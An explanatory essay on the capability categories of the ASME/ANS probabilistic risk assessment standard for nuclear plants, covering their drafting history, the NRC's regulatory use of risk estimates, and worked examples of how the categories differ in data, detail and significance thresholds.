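# Capability categories in the ASME/ANS nuclear risk assessment standard and what they teach drafters of AI standards

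## Nuclear risk models and why their quality had to be judged

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts build a model of the serious accidents that a complex installation such as a nuclear power plant could have, and estimate how often each accident scenario would occur and what its consequences would be. Every operating nuclear plant in the United States has such a model, and plant operators use the results to support requests to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for changes to their licenses. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish a standard for these models. For most of its history, the standard has graded its technical requirements in up to three levels of rigor, called capability categories.

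In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the National Research Council splits the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a long, organized answer to those questions. It is built from accident sequences, and one is enough to show how the arithmetic works.

### One accident sequence in numbers

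Analysts call a plant's loss of its connection to the electric grid an initiating event, which is a disturbance that could damage the reactor core if the plant's safety systems fail to deal with it. At some plants, this event can account for most of the risk from internal events, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024). Analysts estimate its frequency from operating records. The *Loss of Offsite Power 2009 Update* (2011) lists 37 such losses at running US reactors and gives an overall rate of 0.028 per reactor per year of operation, or roughly one every 36 years.

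From then on the plant depends on its own equipment. The failure probabilities below are made-up round figures.

- Two emergency diesel generators should start, and either one can power the cooling pumps. Say each has a 3 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. But the two machines share a design and a maintenance crew, so a single cause can disable both. Say shared causes add 0.0011, for a total of 0.002.
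- A pump that runs on the plant's own steam can still cool the core. Say it fails 5 times in 100.

Leaving out the chance that someone restores power in time, the frequency of the whole sequence is:

0.028 per year × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0000028 per year

That is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about once in 360,000 years of reactor operation.

A real model contains many of these sequences. Analysts lay them out in event trees, branching diagrams that run from an initiating event through each success or failure to an end state. They use fault trees to work out which combinations of component failures would make a whole system fail. They also have to decide what counts as success. *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, an NRC training course, gives the example of needing two out of three pumps within a certain time. The analysts then add up the sequences that lead to the same outcome, as an NRC fact sheet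 explains.

### Measures and parts of a model

The two most important totals in American practice are core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF). CDF is the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The NRC's *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results* (2009) defines these as accidents that uncover and heat the core until severe fuel damage is likely, in enough of the core to harm public health if the radioactive material escaped. LERF is the estimated yearly frequency of large radioactive releases that occur before protective actions such as evacuation take effect. Regulators use CDF as a stand-in for the public's risk of dying later from cancer, and LERF as a stand-in for the risk of early death from radiation.

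A Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models accidents up to core damage. Level 2 models the release of radioactive material from the containment building, and Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries, deaths and economic losses. Most US plants have a Level 1 model with just enough of Level 2 to estimate the large early release frequency (LERF).

Analysts sort the causes of accidents into hazard groups, classes of causes that they can analyze together with the same methods and data. The groups include internal fires, earthquakes, internal floods, high winds, external floods and the "internal events" that begin with equipment faults or operator errors.

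The work is divided into technical elements, and the diesel example involves most of them. Estimating the 0.028 is part of initiating event analysis. Deciding that one diesel is enough is part of success criteria analysis, and working out how shared causes could disable both diesels is part of systems analysis. The 0.03 comes from parameter estimation, also known as data analysis. If the model allowed for operators restoring power, estimating how often they fail would be human reliability analysis. Accident sequence analysis puts the events in order, and quantification is the calculation itself. The NRC considers a PRA incomplete if any element is missing.

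The base PRA is the plant's standing risk model, before anyone adapts it to a particular decision. An application is a specific decision that the PRA supports. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a request to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer may need only a portion of the base PRA, while a program to rank all of a plant's equipment by safety significance may need the complete model.

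### How risk estimates entered licensing

American reactor regulation developed without these numbers. Regulators chose a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand and required backup equipment and engineering margin, an approach they call deterministic. The first large PRA of US reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, appeared in 1975 and caused a political fight over whether nuclear power was safe. K. N. Fleming, a consultant who reviewed the field in the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), recalls that the NRC's next policy statement emphasized uncertainty so heavily that it nearly ended the use of PRA in licensing. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because both major investigations recommended wider use of PRA.

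The Commission formally changed its approach in August 1995, when *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* called for more PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art in methods and data would support. PRA was to complement the deterministic rules and the principle of defense in depth, under which safety never rests on a single barrier or system. The Commission hoped for better safety decisions, more efficient use of its own resources and less unnecessary burden on licensees, the companies that hold the operating licenses. It did not order anyone to produce a PRA, and it said any such requirement would have to come through formal rulemaking.

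The practical instrument was Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in July 1998. It describes how a licensee can use risk estimates to justify a change to its plant's licensing basis, the set of commitments under which the plant operates. The third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), restates five principles that any such change must satisfy. The change must meet current regulations unless the licensee is asking for an exemption, be consistent with defense in depth, and keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small, and the licensee must monitor the effects of the change. NRC staff set numerical guidelines for the size of the risk increase.

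| Increase in CDF, per reactor-year | Increase in LERF, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it even without a calculated total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be under 10⁻⁴ for CDF and 10⁻⁵ for LERF |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Would not normally consider it |

A licensee could benefit substantially. *Nuclear Regulation* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes one case. Under the traditional rules, a utility had to maintain, test and replace about 635 valves and 33 pumps at one plant. Risk analysis put about 515 of the valves and 12 of the pumps in a low-risk group, and the NRC let the utility apply its rules to these less often.

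Suppose the licensee in the diesel example wants a longer permitted repair time, and that this raises each diesel's chance of being unavailable from 0.03 to 0.04. The chance of losing both rises from 0.002 to 0.0027, and the frequency of the sequence rises by 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, just inside the most lenient row of the table. If the steam-driven pump fails 6 times in 100 instead of 5, the increase is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year and the request moves down a row. NRC staff treat the boundaries as deliberately imprecise and examine results near them more closely, so the second digit would not decide a real request, but the answer still depends on a number that the licensee supplied.

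### Models that the licensees had built

Regulatory Guide 1.174 makes the licensee responsible for justifying its methods and data. In the late 1990s, most licensees used models they had built for a narrower purpose, the Individual Plant Examination, in which the NRC asked every plant to search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. According to Fleming, the agency had first tried to require a full-scope PRA from each plant but could not find a legal basis, because no existing licensing requirement depended on one. Nearly all the plants submitted some form of PRA anyway. Most were much simpler than state-of-the-art PRAs, and they "varied widely" in scope, detail and completeness. The NRC had accepted them because they appeared able to reveal weaknesses, a less demanding test than whether they could support a license change.

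Some plants then let their models lapse. The owners of the South Texas Project, by contrast, decided on a PRA as early as 1983, paid for an independent review by Sandia National Laboratories, and upgraded their fire analysis in response. Sandia reviewed a Level 1 PRA that already included earthquakes, and the owners later expanded it to a full Level 2 PRA that also covered low-power and shutdown operation. Much of the industry considered such spending prohibitive. An official at another utility told the GAO that the utility's risk assessment worked for its plant but was less detailed and less costly than those for some newer, larger plants.

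Differences in scope were especially awkward because the thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174 are meant for models that cover all hazard groups and all operating states. A plant that leaves out fires and earthquakes will report a lower CDF than an identical plant that includes them. For example, the National Research Council reports that the owner of Fukushima Daiichi had estimated a CDF of about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at full power, using models that covered only internal events, not earthquakes or tsunamis. The models also treated each reactor separately, so their blackout scenarios included power from a neighboring unit, which was not available to Units 1, 2 and 3 in March 2011.

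According to Fleming, NRC staff could not examine each model whenever a licensee relied on it, for two reasons. They generally did not have the whole PRA, because licensees submitted only the results of the calculations behind a given request. There were also too many requests for the available reviewers. By 2003, the NRC had approved several hundred changes under Regulatory Guide 1.174. Before that guide existed, the lack of agreed criteria had led to long and costly rounds of questions and answers over individual requests.

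The NRC could have required every plant's risk model to be as good as South Texas's. Fleming doubted that there would then have been nearly as many requests. But he also suspected that reaching a consensus on quality might cost more than having every plant copy South Texas, and he thought the industry had exaggerated what South Texas spent. The industry and the NRC chose consensus, which meant a shared standard for judging quality and independent reviewers to apply it.

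### Who writes the rules, and which ones bind

The NRC's Commission sets policy, and its staff reviews what licensees submit. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gives the Commission technical advice and reviewed the draft of the 1995 policy statement. ASME and ANS write engineering standards. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), whose members include every utility licensed to operate a commercial reactor, sets common policy for the industry. NEI also ran a peer review program in which PRA specialists from other plants and consulting firms examined a licensee's model.

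These bodies produce documents of very different legal weight. The NRC's regulations, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, are law, and a licensee must obey them or obtain an exemption.

A regulatory guide describes a method that NRC staff will accept for meeting the regulations. Licensees may use another method if they can show that it supports the findings the NRC has to make. But the NRC warns in Regulatory Guide 1.174 that a licensee who departs from the accepted approach to showing PRA quality may face a broader staff review or be given lower priority.

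Committees of an engineering society, working outside the government, draft a consensus standard, and the American National Standards Institute approves it. The standard places no duty on a licensee by itself, but it gains regulatory standing when the NRC endorses it, often with exceptions and clarifications. The NRC endorses the PRA standard in Regulatory Guide 1.200. Because regulatory guides are not binding, even an endorsed standard remains formally voluntary.

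People disagreed from the start about what such a standard should require. When the NRC invited comments on its draft policy statement, one commenter wanted regulations that would require rigorous, continually updated PRAs. Another feared strict conformance to detailed standards and asked for flexibility. The Commission replied that it would require PRA quality "commensurate with the proposed application".

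In *Assessment of the Quality of Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the ACRS agreed that one can judge a PRA only in light of the decision it supports, and called this the main obstacle to writing a standard in the usual engineering sense. A standard could not define a good PRA as a full-scope one with the most detailed models, because many applications did not need that much work. ASME's drafters were by then trying to get around the problem by defining three categories of quality.

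## How the three categories were drafted, 1999 to 2002

The industry's peer review program graded risk models piece by piece before ASME's drafters did. Owners of boiling water reactors, one of the two reactor types in American plants, designed the program and tested it at three plants. Owners of the other type then adapted it, and in April 2000 NEI sent the NRC a common set of guidelines, known as NEI 00-02.

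### The industry's four grades

A review team usually had five or six members, who read the model's documentation in advance and then spent a week at the plant. They worked through checklists for eleven technical elements, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Peer Review Process Guidance* (2006), a revision that left the original main text unchanged. Each element had several sub-elements, and the team had to agree on a grade from 1 to 4 for each sub-element. The last column of the table gives the category that ASME's drafters later matched to each grade.

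| Grade | What the analysis could support | Example | ASME category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a plant's weaknesses | The Individual Plant Examination | None |
| 2 | Ranking equipment by risk, alongside deterministic analysis | Ranking motor-operated valves for a testing program | I |
| 3 | Judging safety significance in requests to the NRC, with deterministic support | Evaluating maintenance done while the reactor runs | II |
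| 4 | Serving as the primary basis for a licensing position | Replacing fixed operating limits with a live risk monitor | III |

The diesel generator example shows how the grades differed in treating failures with shared causes. At Grade 1, analysts could use generic industry values for such failures. At Grade 2, they could still use generic values but had to follow a published procedure to work out which components might fail together. At Grade 3, they also checked the values and the groupings against the plant's own operating experience. Grade 4 required the full procedure, and NEI expected few models to have many elements at that grade.

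Reviewers gave a summary grade to each of the eleven elements but not to the model as a whole. NEI considered the reviewers' recommendations more valuable than the grades because the recommendations showed a utility where to focus its effort. A model could support a Grade 3 application even if some sub-elements fell below Grade 3, but the utility had to assess how much those shortfalls mattered to the decision.

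### Draft 10 and its 900 "shalls"

ASME began writing its standard in January 1998 and issued Draft 10 for public comment in February 1999, according to the NRC's (2001) letter to the society. Draft 10 set the same requirements for every model, whatever its use.

On June 28, 2000, the drafters told a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards about the reaction. The committee's transcript, *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), is the fullest account of how the categories came about. Sidney Bernsen, who chaired the ASME committee that had to approve the standard, reported 49 responses containing well over 2,000 comments and suggestions.

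Ron Simard, who chaired the team of experts writing the standard, said that many commenters found Draft 10 too prescriptive. Someone had counted the requirements that used "shall", the word that marks an obligation in a standard, and Simard's colleague Karl Fleming, who later wrote the NRC's 2003 review of the field, put the total at more than 900. The complaint that bothered the team most was that so many obligations made the draft hard to use for any particular application. Commenters also wanted the standard to reflect that some applications require much less of a model than others, and that existing models varied widely. By then, more than half the plants had been through a peer review, and their owners wanted credit for it.

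Fleming criticized Draft 10 for having the most requirements for systems analysis and data analysis, the parts of a PRA that worried specialists least, and fewer for the difficult parts.

### Three columns in Draft 12

Some of the team rebuilt the document instead of going down the list and negotiating some of the "shalls" into "shoulds", which Fleming called "a frankly silly exercise". ASME issued the rebuilt version, Draft 12, in June 2000.

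The drafters started from the properties any model needs to count as a PRA, such as completeness, proper treatment of dependencies and fidelity to the actual plant. For each of nine technical elements, they wrote a few high-level requirements that state the element's objective and apply in all three categories. These requirements kept the word "shall". Under each one, the drafters put detailed supporting requirements in a table with a column for each category.

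Some rows had the same text in all three columns. Most documentation rows did, because reviewers cannot determine a category without adequate records. In other rows, the required work increased from left to right. The data rows, for example, required a single estimate in the first column, a mean value in the second, and a full treatment of uncertainty in the third.

The drafters defined the categories by the kind of decision being made. Category I was for decisions that a utility would normally make on deterministic grounds, with the model adding some insight. Category II was the minimum for a typical risk-informed request to the NRC, and Category III was for decisions that depended heavily on the absolute numbers. Fleming explained the boundary between Categories I and II with an NRC program for testing motor-operated valves. A utility that tested every valve and used its model only to decide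 which to test first needed Category I. A utility that wanted to leave some valves out was asking to relax a rule, so it needed Category II to calculate the added risk.

Robert Budnitz stressed at the meeting that the standard told analysts what to do, not how to do it. The industry had built about a hundred PRAs using various methods, and the team did not want to declare any of them wrong for using one acceptable method instead of another. This left some requirements rather loose, such as a high-level requirement for a "reasonably complete" treatment of initiating events. Budnitz defended "reasonably" by saying that no PRA is ever complete, since analysts have to screen out whatever is unimportant. The analyst therefore had to decide what was reasonable, and the peer reviewers had to agree.

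### Why the model got no grade

Like the peer reviewers before them, the drafters refused to grade a model as a whole. Fleming, who had taken part in about ten peer reviews, doubted that any plant had a model that was Category I throughout. Every model was stronger in some areas than in others. One might treat ordinary shutdowns and pipe breaks extremely well but be weak on station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power.

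A single grade would have hidden this and made improvement more expensive. Under Draft 12, a licensee first worked out which parts of its model mattered to the application and which category each part needed. It then compared the model with the supporting requirements for those parts only. Where the model fell short, the licensee could improve it or add a separate analysis to cover the gap. A utility that wanted a longer repair time for a diesel generator could spend its money on the blackout sequences and leave less relevant parts for later.

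Another of Fleming's reasons for having several levels was that everyone would be expected to reach "one line in the sand" and stop there. Category III gave analysts something to aim for after they had met the requirements for today's applications.

### Could a simple model miss what matters?

Mario Bonaca, a member of the subcommittee, was uneasy about the first step of this process, in which the licensee had to decide which parts of the model mattered before it knew whether the model was good enough. In his experience, PRAs regularly revealed dependencies that electrical and mechanical engineers had not imagined, mostly in support systems. For some plant changes, he expected a Category III model to give a different result from a Category I model, and a licensee with only the Category I model would have no way of knowing that the results differed.

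In his example, a utility with a very simple PRA takes two safety systems out of service for maintenance, and the model includes both. The utility also removes a component from a support system that has no official safety role. A safety function depends on this component, but nobody recognizes this and the model omits it, so the calculated risk looks acceptable.

Fleming, one of the drafters, agreed that a PRA needs a "critical mass" and said that the Category I requirements were meant to guarantee it. Later in the meeting, he said that the team had not intended to excuse anyone from finding the dependencies, although he would have to check the wording. A Category I analyst could treat dependencies conservatively, which means overstating their contribution to risk, but still had to look for them.

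This was the best reply, because a model that met such a requirement would contain the component in Bonaca's example. But it depended on the detailed text and on peer reviewers who could spot omissions. Ray Schneider of Westinghouse argued that Category I elements could support sound decisions because they tended to overestimate risk. That tendency helps much less when analysts have left out a dependency than when they know about it and have treated it pessimistically, unless the other overestimates happen to be large enough to make up for the omission.

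Fleming also pointed out that no real model was Category I throughout. Bonaca agreed, but said the standard would allow such a model and that it "would be a dog". Bernsen suggested that users could check at the end whether their results were reasonable. Bonaca had read the requirements for checking a Category I calculation and thought they were too loose to verify much.

Bonaca asked only for a clear warning in the text that anyone who limits a model in advance may miss something. Thomas Kress, another member, suggested using the more stringent category in doubtful cases.

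Kress also found a circularity in a proposal from the subcommittee's chairman, George Apostolakis, who wanted to tie the categories to Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide's chart plots the increase in risk against the plant's total risk, with darker shading where NRC staff will look more closely. Apostolakis thought Category II suited the pale region and Category III the dark one, and he saw no role for Category I. Kress objected that a licensee needs its total CDF to find its place on the chart, and that only a Category III model would supply a trustworthy total. Apostolakis called this a purist's point, because some newer plants had an estimated CDF of around 10⁻⁶ and would still be in the pale region even if the true figure were ten times higher.

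### A million and a half dollars

Apostolakis also doubted that the categories were worth the trouble. He asked Fleming what a utility would pay to turn a minimal, outdated model into a good one. Fleming estimated $1 million for the Level 1 part and perhaps half a million for Level 2. He agreed that a utility with such a model would not have to agonize over categories at all. Apostolakis said that the industry and the regulator were spending as much arguing about quality as the work would cost.

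John Sieber answered that a million dollars does matter in a nuclear plant's budget, and that keeping a PRA current takes at least two full-time employees. Fleming himself argued that utilities should be able to spend first on the parts they need first. Fleming's figures cover a single plant, and he gave them from memory in a meeting, so they are not enough to establish whether grading saved the industry money. They suggest that the difference in cost between a poor model and a good one was smaller than the talk of "huge resources" implied.

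### Examples that might tie the regulator's hands

Section 1.5 of Draft 12 listed typical applications under each category, and this list caused more trouble than anything else in the document.

The drafters had put a provision of the NRC's maintenance rule under Category I. It makes utilities assess the risk before they take equipment out of service. William Shack found this placement odd, because maintenance can leave unusual combinations of equipment out of service, which is where a detailed model is most useful. Bonaca's example of the overlooked component was about the same provision. Fleming conceded the technical point but explained that utilities had to obey the rule anyway and that the NRC had not required them to improve their models first. The drafters had also been more lenient than the peer review program they were copying, since the Nuclear Energy Institute listed evaluations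 of maintenance on a running plant under Grade 3, the equivalent of Category II.

Apostolakis worried that licensees might use the list to resist requests from NRC staff. OMB Circular A-119, a White House budget office directive, tells federal agencies to use national consensus standards as far as they can. A licensee might argue that the standard called for only Category I, and that staff who asked for more were defying the directive. Apostolakis was happy for the categories to help licensees prepare for the staff's questions, as long as they did not limit what the staff could ask. Robert Uhrig thought the danger was slight, because the NRC could reject or modify any part of a standard.

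Before he brought up the directive, Apostolakis had asked whether anyone had ever come to the NRC with what was now a Category I model and had the staff accept it. Fleming replied that the original grades were based on the successes and failures of actual applications, especially at the South Texas Project. Apostolakis said that South Texas had a Category III model and that he knew of no case in which the staff had not raised Category III questions. When he asked about the maintenance rule, Fleming said that Category I captured what the industry was generally doing. Category I therefore rested largely on current practice, which nobody had shown to be good enough, whereas Category III had a record of success behind it.

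Simard said the team might remove the examples. He insisted that the categories described applications, not models, and that NRC staff should judge particular cases. Draft 12 accordingly called them "application categories". The later name, "capability categories", emphasizes the analysis.

### Fine lines and different answers

Several members had trouble telling the categories apart. Apostolakis thought Category I was clearly separate but called the line between II and III "a very fine one", and he noticed that ranking equipment appeared as an example under both. In one table, Category I called for an "understanding" of the effect of uncertainties and Category II for a "sound understanding". Fleming said the team did not mean that the understanding in Category I could be unsound. Such wording was partly left over from an earlier scheme that distinguished the categories by "shall", "should"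 and "may". Bonaca questioned one "may" that was still in the draft.

Sieber raised a larger limitation. He concluded that the draft would make models more complete but would otherwise do little to help two teams analyzing the same plant get similar numbers. The problem was worst in human reliability analysis. Apostolakis recalled European benchmark exercises in which a single team got results that differed by orders of magnitude when it switched methods. Draft 12 did not name a method for this element, and Apostolakis did not want it to, because specialists had not agreed on one. A sub-element could therefore meet a category's requirements and still produce a number that another competent team would dispute. Bernsen expected results to converge over the years as peer reviewers carried ideas from plant to plant.

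Bonaca thought the drafters had shifted responsibility onto those reviewers. Consultants had built most of the models, and a typical utility had only one or two PRA specialists. NEI required every reviewer to have worked on or managed at least one PRA, and set minimum years of experience. ASME's team had removed similar conditions from its draft. Richard Hill of General Electric explained that someone can have many years of experience and still not know the subject. He added that utilities now updated their models instead of building new ones, so a requirement to have performed a PRA would soon leave nobody eligible.

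Before the meeting ended, Apostolakis proposed that the NRC apply the standard to its own simplified plant models, known as SPAR models. Michael Cheok of the NRC staff guessed they would probably rate below Category I.

### The committee's letter

The full Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) heard from the drafters in mid-July and wrote to the NRC's executive director on July 20. Its letter, *Proposed Final ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000), supported the three categories, which the committee thought dealt "reasonably with the wide range of risk-informed decisions". The committee asked ASME to explain the differences among them more clearly, especially in the treatment of uncertainty, and to add explanatory text to a document that was mostly tables.

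The committee insisted that meeting the standard should not by itself win the NRC's acceptance. An engineer who follows an ordinary ASME design standard knows what the product will be, but models of very different quality could meet this one, so NRC staff would still have to judge each case. The committee valued the standard for helping the staff find a model's weak elements and for giving everyone a common language. It also explained why a model's quality should be judged by the decision it supports. If a decision is insensitive to whether operators recover failed equipment, a model that omits recovery is no worse for that purpose.

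Two recommendations concerned how licensees would use the standard. The committee wanted ASME to delete Section 1.5's discussion of which category each regulatory application needed, because it could mislead people. The ASME representatives had said only that they would consider revising it. The committee also asked for guidance on the supplementary analyses that a licensee could use where its model fell short, because these analyses could add to the staff's work if nothing indicated how thorough they had to be.

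### The first edition

In June 2000, Bernsen hoped ASME's governing board would approve the standard by the end of the year. The team was still working on another version, Revision 13, when the NRC wrote to ASME in January 2001. ASME issued the first edition on April 5, 2002.

The standard had the same scope as Draft 12. It covered internal events at full power, excluding fires, with a Level 1 model and enough of Level 2 to estimate LERF. It also kept the drafters' central choices, which were to have three categories and to apply them to supporting requirements rather than whole models. ASME left users to work out which category each part of an application needed, which later gave the NRC's expectations a great deal of weight.

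The NRC adopted the same unit of judgment in November 2002, when it published a draft of the regulatory guide that would endorse the standard. In that draft, a "part" of a PRA means a piece of the analysis for which the standard has a supporting requirement. The staff also took a position close to Bonaca's. They wrote that the application ultimately determines how detailed a model must be, but that every model needs enough detail to capture the dependencies designed into the plant, including those on support systems and operator actions.

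Plants that had already been peer reviewed held grades on the older scale. In August 2002, NEI sent the NRC a draft of its guidance on how a utility could use those results to show that it met the ASME standard. The utility had to do a self-assessment, so a Grade 3 from an earlier review did not automatically become a Category II.

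## What each of the three categories required

The American Nuclear Society wrote separate standards for the fires, earthquakes and other external hazards that the first edition had left out, and in 2008 the two societies combined all the standards into one document, according to the foreword of ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). They issued a revision, RA-Sa-2009, in February 2009, and the NRC endorsed it the next month.

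The 2009 edition defines the categories by three attributes of the analysis: its scope and level of detail, its use of plant-specific information, and its realism. Draft 12 had defined them by the kind of decision. Users of the 2009 edition still have to work out which category a decision needs.

### Detail, plant data and realism

| Attribute | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
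| Scope and level of detail | Enough to rank contributors by system or train | Enough to rank the significant contributors by component | Enough to rank all contributors by component |
| Plant-specific information | Generic data and models, except for the plant's unique features | Plant-specific data and models for the significant contributors | Plant-specific data and models for all contributors, where available |
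| Realism | Departures from realism have a moderate effect on the conclusions | The effect is small | The effect is negligible |

A contributor is anything that adds to the estimated risk, such as an accident sequence, an equipment failure or an operator error. The Category II column also appears in *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute.

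A train is one of several sets of equipment that do the same job. In the diesel generator example, a Category I model could show that emergency power matters a great deal and that each diesel train matters about equally. It would not have to show whether the problem is in the generator, in the breaker that connects it to the plant, or in a valve that supplies its cooling water. A Category II model would have to show this if these failures contribute significantly to the risk.

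Generic information comes from the industry as a whole. For example, Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) compiled average failure data for components at US plants, using records through 2020. An analyst who takes a value from such a source assumes that the plant's pumps are about as reliable as those at other plants. Category I permits this assumption unless the plant has an unusual design or way of operating.

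Realism concerns the simplifications analysts make instead of working out what would really happen. During a blackout, for example, an analyst might assume that the steam-driven pump stops as soon as its control batteries run out, even though operators may be able to keep it running by hand. The 2009 edition gives no numbers for "moderate", "small" and "negligible", so analysts and their reviewers have to judge how much such an assumption distorts the results.

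The 2009 edition warns users not to assume that Category I models overstate risk the most, although the table gives that impression. Ray Schneider had defended Category I on roughly those grounds in 2000. Greater detail and realism often remove pessimism from a model, but a simple treatment of failures with shared causes, or of accidents that start in support systems, can make the estimated risk too low.

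The NRC described the range as running from the minimum that each technical element needs to serve its purpose, through current good practice, to the state of the art. It equated current good practice with Category II.

### How the requirements fit together

The standard breaks the three general attributes into hundreds of small requirements, because nobody can check a whole model against the attributes themselves. ASME (2013), a training manual for the 2009 edition, covers 40 high-level requirements for internal events alone. The number per area ranges from three for systems analysis to nine for human reliability analysis.

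Data analysis has five high-level requirements, with 33 supporting requirements beneath them. The fourth high-level requirement, HLR-DA-D, is that estimates must rest on relevant generic and plant-specific evidence, and each must come with a description of its uncertainty. The supporting requirements under it, numbered DA-D1, DA-D2 and so on, list what analysts must do to meet that objective. Each starts with a verb in capitals, such as IDENTIFY or CALCULATE.

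As in Draft 12, the high-level requirements apply in every category. Reviewers use only the supporting requirements beneath each one to decide whether a model meets it.

Even a single supporting requirement can be hard to judge, because analysts may apply it dozens of times in one model. A requirement for systems analysis, for example, applies to every system. The NRC held that a model still meets such a requirement if it meets it for most systems and the exceptions look like oversights. If the analysts ignored the requirement throughout, the model fails it. Either way, the licensee has to correct each exception or show that it does not matter to the application.

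Many supporting requirements still read the same for two or all three categories. Some tasks are either done or not done. For example, EPRI (2013), in its guidelines for data analysis, cites DA-E2, which requires analysts in every category to document why they chose a particular starting distribution for a statistical estimate. In other cases, the drafters put the difference between categories in a neighboring requirement and saw no need to repeat it. Sometimes they had nothing more to require for Category III, so it shares a column with Category II.

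The NRC sometimes disagreed with the drafters about where the columns should differ. In the fire requirements, Category I required analysts to trace electrical cables through fire areas, while Category II required tracing them through the units into which analysts had divided the plant for the fire analysis. Another requirement already let analysts use fire areas as those units, so NRC staff called the distinction unnecessary and merged the two columns.

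For internal floods, the staff wanted a bigger difference between Categories I and II. Analysts had to consider equipment that ends up under water or gets sprayed. Under the societies' wording, a Category II analyst could exclude other kinds of damage, such as damage from a broken pipe whipping around, by noting that they were out of scope. The staff allowed this only in Category I. Category II analysts would have to assess such damage at least qualitatively, using conservative assumptions.

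The staff also added a requirement, DA-D9, to estimate the chance that a repair comes too late to prevent core damage. It reads the same in all three categories. The standard already required analysts to collect data on how quickly plants repair failed equipment, but it did not require this estimate.

### What counts as significant

Two of the three definitions of Category II depend on the word "significant", which the standard defines with numerical thresholds. To find the significant accident sequences, analysts rank all sequences by frequency and add them up from the top until they reach 95% of the CDF or LERF. Any other sequence that contributes more than about 1% by itself is also significant.

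The standard sets separate thresholds for basic events, the individual equipment failures and human errors from which analysts build the sequences. A basic event is significant if it passes either of two tests.

- Its Fussell-Vesely importance is greater than 0.005. This is the share of the total risk that comes from sequences in which the event occurs.
- Its risk achievement worth is greater than 2. This is the factor by which the total risk would rise if the event were certain to happen.

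The two measures are closely related. Let *p* be the event's probability, *ap* the combined frequency of all the sequences that include it, and *b* the frequency of everything else. Then:

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) = *ap* / (*ap* + *b*)

Risk achievement worth (RAW) = (*a* + *b*) / (*ap* + *b*) = 1 + FV × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The blackout sequence in the diesel example had a frequency of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Suppose the plant's CDF from internal events is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The sequence contributes 14% of the total and is clearly significant. The steam-driven pump also passes both tests easily. It fails 5 times in 100, and if it appears in no other sequence, its failure has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.14. If the pump were certain to fail, the sequence would be 20 times as frequent and the CDF would rise to about 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the pump's risk achievement worth is about 3.7.

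The second test is for equipment that rarely fails but that the plant cannot do without. For a valve that fails once in 10,000 demands, the formula gives a risk achievement worth of 2 when the Fussell-Vesely importance is only about 0.0001, one-fiftieth of what the first test requires.

When assigning categories, analysts measure significance within a hazard group, not against the plant's total risk, so a sequence that adds little to the total can count as significant. If high winds contribute only 10⁻⁷ per year to the CDF, a wind sequence with a frequency of just over 10⁻⁹ per year is significant, although a fire sequence a hundred times more frequent might not be. Analysts therefore cannot use a large estimate for one hazard to justify careless work on another. NRC staff enforced this principle in the fire requirements. The standard had compared the risk from neglected fires with the risk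 from internal events, and the staff changed the comparison to the total fire risk.

That fire requirement also shows how far apart Categories II and III can be. Analysts save effort by dropping compartments where a fire would do little harm. In Category II, those compartments together must account for less than 10% of the estimated CDF from fires and less than 10% of the LERF. In Category III, both limits are 1%.

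For many requirements, Category II amounts to Category III work on the significant contributors and Category I work on the rest. Category III requires the same care with nearly everything. ASME gave this overlap between Categories II and III as its reason for removing Category III in 2022.

The thresholds involve some judgment. One provision of the standard, for deciding whether a gap in a model matters to an application, covered the sequences that make up 90% of the risk. NRC staff raised this to 95% to match the definition. A Sandia National Laboratories comparison of the staff's positions shows that the next revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200 had its own glossary entries for significant sequences and significant basic events.

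### Three requirements up close

DA-D1 covers how analysts estimate quantities such as the chance that a pump fails to start. In Category I, they can use generic values except where the plant has unique features. Those features need plant-specific estimates, which analysts can adapt from generic information if the plant has no data. In Category II, they must use both generic and plant-specific evidence for significant basic events, but can use generic values for the rest. Category III requires both kinds of evidence for all basic events.

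In both higher categories, analysts can rely on plant data alone if they can justify that there is enough of it. Otherwise they must combine it with generic data through Bayesian updating, a statistical method that adjusts an initial estimate according to the evidence. The standard also mentioned equivalent statistical processes, but NRC staff objected that no other approved process was available.

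In human reliability analysis, HR-G1 determines which operator errors need detailed analysis. Category I allows conservative estimates for all of them, often screening values, which are deliberately high probabilities used in place of detailed analysis. Category II requires detailed analysis of the significant errors and allows screening values for the others, while Category III requires detailed analysis of every error.

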